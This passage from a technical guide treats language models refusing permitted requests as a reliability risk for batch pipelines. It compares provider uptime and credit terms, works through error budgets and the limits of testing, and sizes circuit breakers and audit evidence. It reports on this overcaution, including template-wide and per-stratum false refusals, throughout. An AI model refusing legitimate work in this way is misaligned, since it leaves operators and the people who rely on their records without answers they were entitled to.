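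Anthropic promises the least. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* provides the services and their outputs "as is" and "as available", and makes the customer responsible for judging whether the outputs suit the task. *Service tiers* describes ordinary access as "best-effort availability". Anthropic no longer sells its priority service, which has a 99.5% uptime target and excludes the newest models, but still provides it to customers with existing commitments. Anthropic gives no credit for refused requests and charges for them in some policy areas.

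| Provider | Published uptime | Does a refusal count as a failure? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Best effort | There is no uptime promise for it to count against | No credits. Liability limited to 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI | 99.9% on Scale Tier | Depends on the contract | Some enterprise contracts give credits for slow answers |
| Google | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | No | 10%, 25% or 50% of the month's bill for the service |
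| Microsoft | 99.9% | Blocked answers don't. Blocked requests are disputable | 10% of fees below 99.9%, 25% below 99% |

Microsoft's figures come from its December 2025 edition, and Redress Compliance, a consultancy, still listed the same credits in October 2026. Google's credits are the customer's only remedy for missed uptime, and the customer has to claim them within 30 days with log files that show the downtime. Google's uptime promise lists two methods for single requests and no batch service.

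None of these published agreements includes a maximum refusal rate, but Microsoft does compensate business email customers when its spam filter wrongly blocks too many messages. Under its agreement, customers can claim a credit of 25% of their fee if the filter wrongly blocks more than one in 250,000 messages, rising to 50% above one in 10,000 and 100% above one in 100. On the same scale, a model provider with a false-refusal rate of 0.2% would owe its customers a 50% credit.

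A similar promise for language models might have exceptions like those in the email agreement. Microsoft doesn't count messages that are mostly in languages other than English, that a policy rule blocks, or that arrive in the junk folder. A model provider might exclude subjects that it blocks intentionally, such as toxicology, and requests that a fallback model answers. Customers must submit the complete messages so that Microsoft can estimate the false-positive rate, but a hospital might not be allowed to hand over refused patient reports.

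Anthropic's terms allow changes that both parties sign, so a large customer could try to negotiate a refusal limit. Without one, the operator carries the risk of every false refusal.

### Applying a provider's average to one template

An operator might take comfort from an average such as Anthropic's statement at Fable 5's launch that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If one customer accounts for a share *w* of all sessions, the average limits that customer's rate only to

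customer's rate ≤ 5% / *w*

If the average block rate across Anthropic's traffic is below 5%, a customer with half of that traffic could have a rate of at most 10%. For a customer with 5% of the traffic or less, the limit is 100%, so the average rules out nothing. For example, if one in every 25 equal-sized customers had every session blocked and the others had none, the average would be 4%.

The average is also measured per session, and a batch job has no sessions. If a session contains 20 requests and 5% of sessions trigger the filter, the share of affected requests could be anywhere from 0.25% to 5%, depending on whether the filter stops one request or all 20 in each affected session. An operator who knows only that the records resemble typical traffic could use the average as a rough first guess, but a small test of the actual template would be more informative.

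### Objectives and error budgets

Google's handbook on running reliable services describes how a team can express reliability in numbers it can act on. An indicator is the quantity the team measures, such as the share of records with an answer. A service-level objective is the target for that indicator over a stated period. A service-level agreement is a contract with consequences if the service misses a target.

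The error budget is the amount of failure the objective permits, or 100% minus the target. The team may take risks such as releasing new features until the budget runs out, and then it stops most releases and works on reliability. A pipeline operator can stop changing templates in the same way, but can't stop the provider from changing its filter.

The pipeline with two million records a day processes 730 million a year. A 99.5% target allows 3.65 million of them to fail. The table shows how long a template-wide refusal would take to use up this yearly failure budget if every record went through that template and the operator recovered none.

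| Yearly target | Records that may fail | Time for a template-wide refusal to use them all |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7,300,000 | 88 hours |
| 99.5% | 3,650,000 | 44 hours |
| 99.9% | 730,000 | 9 hours |
| 99.99% | 73,000 | 53 minutes |

Suppose such a refusal starts at 8 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday. The model refuses five million records in those 60 hours, 1.4 times as many as a 99.5% target allows for the whole year. Measured by days instead, the pipeline would have met a daily target of 99.5% on 361 of 365 days, or 98.9%. That would look like a good year despite the lost records, so the operator should report both the days missed and the number of records lost.

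A template could also meet its 99.5% target all year while the model refused every record in a stratum that made up 0.3% of the traffic. The operator therefore needs several objectives at once, for instance:

| What the operator promises | Target | What happens after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Every record has exactly one final state | The program holds back the table |
| Answers per template | 99.5% each day, within 24 hours of arrival | The team stops changing the template until it finds the cause |
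| Answers per stratum | At least 95% each day in strata with 1,000 or more daily records | The table marks the stratum as incomplete |
| Detection | The pipeline stops a fully blocked stratum of that size within 30 minutes | The team corrects the alarm and repeats the test |
| Unreviewed records | No more than 1,200, and none older than five days | The operator adds reviewers or pauses the largest source |

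The two rows on answers cover only records that the provider's rules permit. The operator should list the restricted records separately so that nobody can improve the figures by later declaring refusals correct.

A stratum with 1,000 records a day receives one about every 86 seconds, so an alarm that needs ten refusals in a row takes about 14 minutes on average. The 30-minute limit leaves room for slow periods. The limit on unreviewed records comes from the earlier review-queue example. Strata with fewer than 1,000 records a day need a longer period, such as 30 days, or a person who reads every refusal.

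### How far testing can go

The hardest promise to support is that template-wide refusals will be rare. By the rule of three, an operator needs about 300 consecutive releases without one to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of releases cause them. At one release a week, that takes nearly six years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 473 releases, or about nine years.

Butler and Finelli described an extreme version of this problem in 1993. For software that controls aircraft, a common goal is less than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Even a thousand copies running at once would need over 340 years. Butler and Finelli also concluded that methods that predict reliability from how quickly engineers find and remove faults need too much testing.

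Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that a long record without failures supports only a modest prediction. If the operator starts with no opinion about the failure rate, so that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then after *n* clean releases

chance that the next *m* releases are all clean = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

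After a year of 52 clean weekly releases, the chance of another clean year is 53/105, or about 50%. After 300 clean releases, the chance that the next 300 will also be clean is about 50%. A prior based on the operator's earlier releases could support a higher estimate.

A pipeline needs far less reliability than an aircraft, but 300 releases are still hard to accumulate because they have to be comparable. Anthropic changed what an unchanged template would encounter on Fable 5 several times within 59 days, and over six years an operator would probably replace every model in the pipeline. Releasing more often doesn't solve this. An operator who released a new version of each of 50 templates every week would reach 300 releases in six weeks, but nearly all of them might have passed through the same version of the provider's filter.

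### Limiting the loss instead

Engineers have a reasonable reply to this pessimism. An operator who can't show how often a template-wide refusal will happen may still be able to show how much damage one could do. Releasing changes in stages, stopping automatically, keeping a different model ready and holding refused records all limit the damage, whatever the frequency. The number of records that the model refuses before the pipeline stops is at most

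worst loss = traffic rate × (detection time + stopping time) + records in flight

where the records in flight are those the pipeline has sent but not yet received answers for.

In the live stream of two million records a day, about 23 records arrive each second and about 460 are in flight. A circuit breaker that detects the fault and stops the stream within ten seconds limits the loss to 23.1 × 10 + 460, or about 700 records. If the breaker fails and an engineer stops the stream after 15 minutes, the loss is 23.1 × 900 + 460, or about 21,300.

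When an operator submits all 20 daily batches at once, every record is in flight.

| How the operator sends the records | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Live stream, the breaker works within 10 seconds | 700 |
| Live stream, an engineer stops it after 15 minutes | 21,300 |
| Batches of 100,000, one at a time | 100,000 |
| Batches of 100,000, two at a time | 200,000 |
| All 20 batches at once | 2,000,000 |

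The batch figures assume the program checks each finished batch before submitting another. Sending one batch at a time gives the best protection, but at an hour per batch, the day's work would take 20 hours.

These limits can support a yearly promise even if nobody knows how often refusals occur. If every weekly release caused a template-wide refusal that took an engineer 15 minutes to stop, the yearly loss would be 52 × 21,300, or about 1.1 million records. That is 0.15% of the traffic, well within the budget for a 99.5% target. If all batches were submitted at once, two such refusals in a year would exceed that budget.

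However, the breaker prevents further refusals by holding records back, and those records don't get answers either. If correcting the template took two days each time, millions of records would miss the 24-hour deadline. The operator also needs a quick way to restore the old template or a second model with enough capacity, and neither is certain to work. Through design, the operator can limit how many refusals reach the downstream table but can't guarantee that every record gets an answer on time.

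The formula must also use the detection time for the fault that takes longest to detect, which may not be the most severe. In the earlier stratum with 20,000 records a day, the ten-in-a-row alarm stops a total block after about 15 refusals, but if the filter refuses only half the records, the stratum loses about 1,000 records before the alarm goes off. A CUSUM chart would stop the half block after about 55 refusals. If a program records refusals as "No", neither alarm goes off and the formula sets no limit.

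An operator can guard against blind spots in the automatic detector with a fixed cap. For example, the pipeline might stop after 100,000 records until a person has read a sample of the answers and approved the next group. The cap doesn't depend on the detector, though a small sample could still miss a rare stratum.

Design evidence is much more practical than waiting for clean releases because the operator can run tests as often as necessary. Feeding saved refusals to the pipeline 300 times might take a day. If the breaker stops the pipeline every time, its failure rate for that kind of refusal is probably below 1%. These drills should vary the stratum and the share and form of the refusals, because repeating the same drill 300 times would test only one case.

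The operator can make a much stronger promise about the size of a loss than about its frequency. A contract could state that no single event will cause the model to refuse more than 25,000 records before the pipeline stops, and cite recent drill results as evidence. A promise that such events will happen in fewer than 1% of releases would be little more than a guess.

### Evidence to request

A buyer or auditor who wants to check these promises can ask for the following.

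| Evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| A reconciliation for a past day that the auditor chooses | Every identifier in the source system has one final state |
| Refusal counts for each template and stratum | Exact totals and dates, including refusals that a fallback model later recovered |
| Tests of the refusal detector | Results for each language and sensitive topic, and what the program does with a blank or partial answer |
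| A list of template releases and known provider changes | How many changes the record of success covers, and every template-wide refusal with its duration and losses |
| Logs of stop drills | The slowest time to stop, including partial blocks. The auditor should watch one drill |
| The limits on batches and records in flight | Code that enforces them, since a written policy is easy to ignore under a deadline |
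| Tests of the fallback model | How often it refuses the same records as the first model, and how its labels differ |
| Accuracy on known answers | Separate results for the first model, the fallback model and the reviewers |
| The review queue over the past 90 days | Its greatest length and the age of its oldest record |
| The provider contract | Definitions of uptime and failure, whether it covers batch jobs, and the deadline for claims |
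| The records that the provider intends to refuse | Where the pipeline sends them, and whether published tables disclose the gap |

The auditor can also plant a few test records in the source system and have the pipeline receive saved refusals when it processes them. If one of those records appears as a "No" in the final table, the operator can't yet make any of the three promises.
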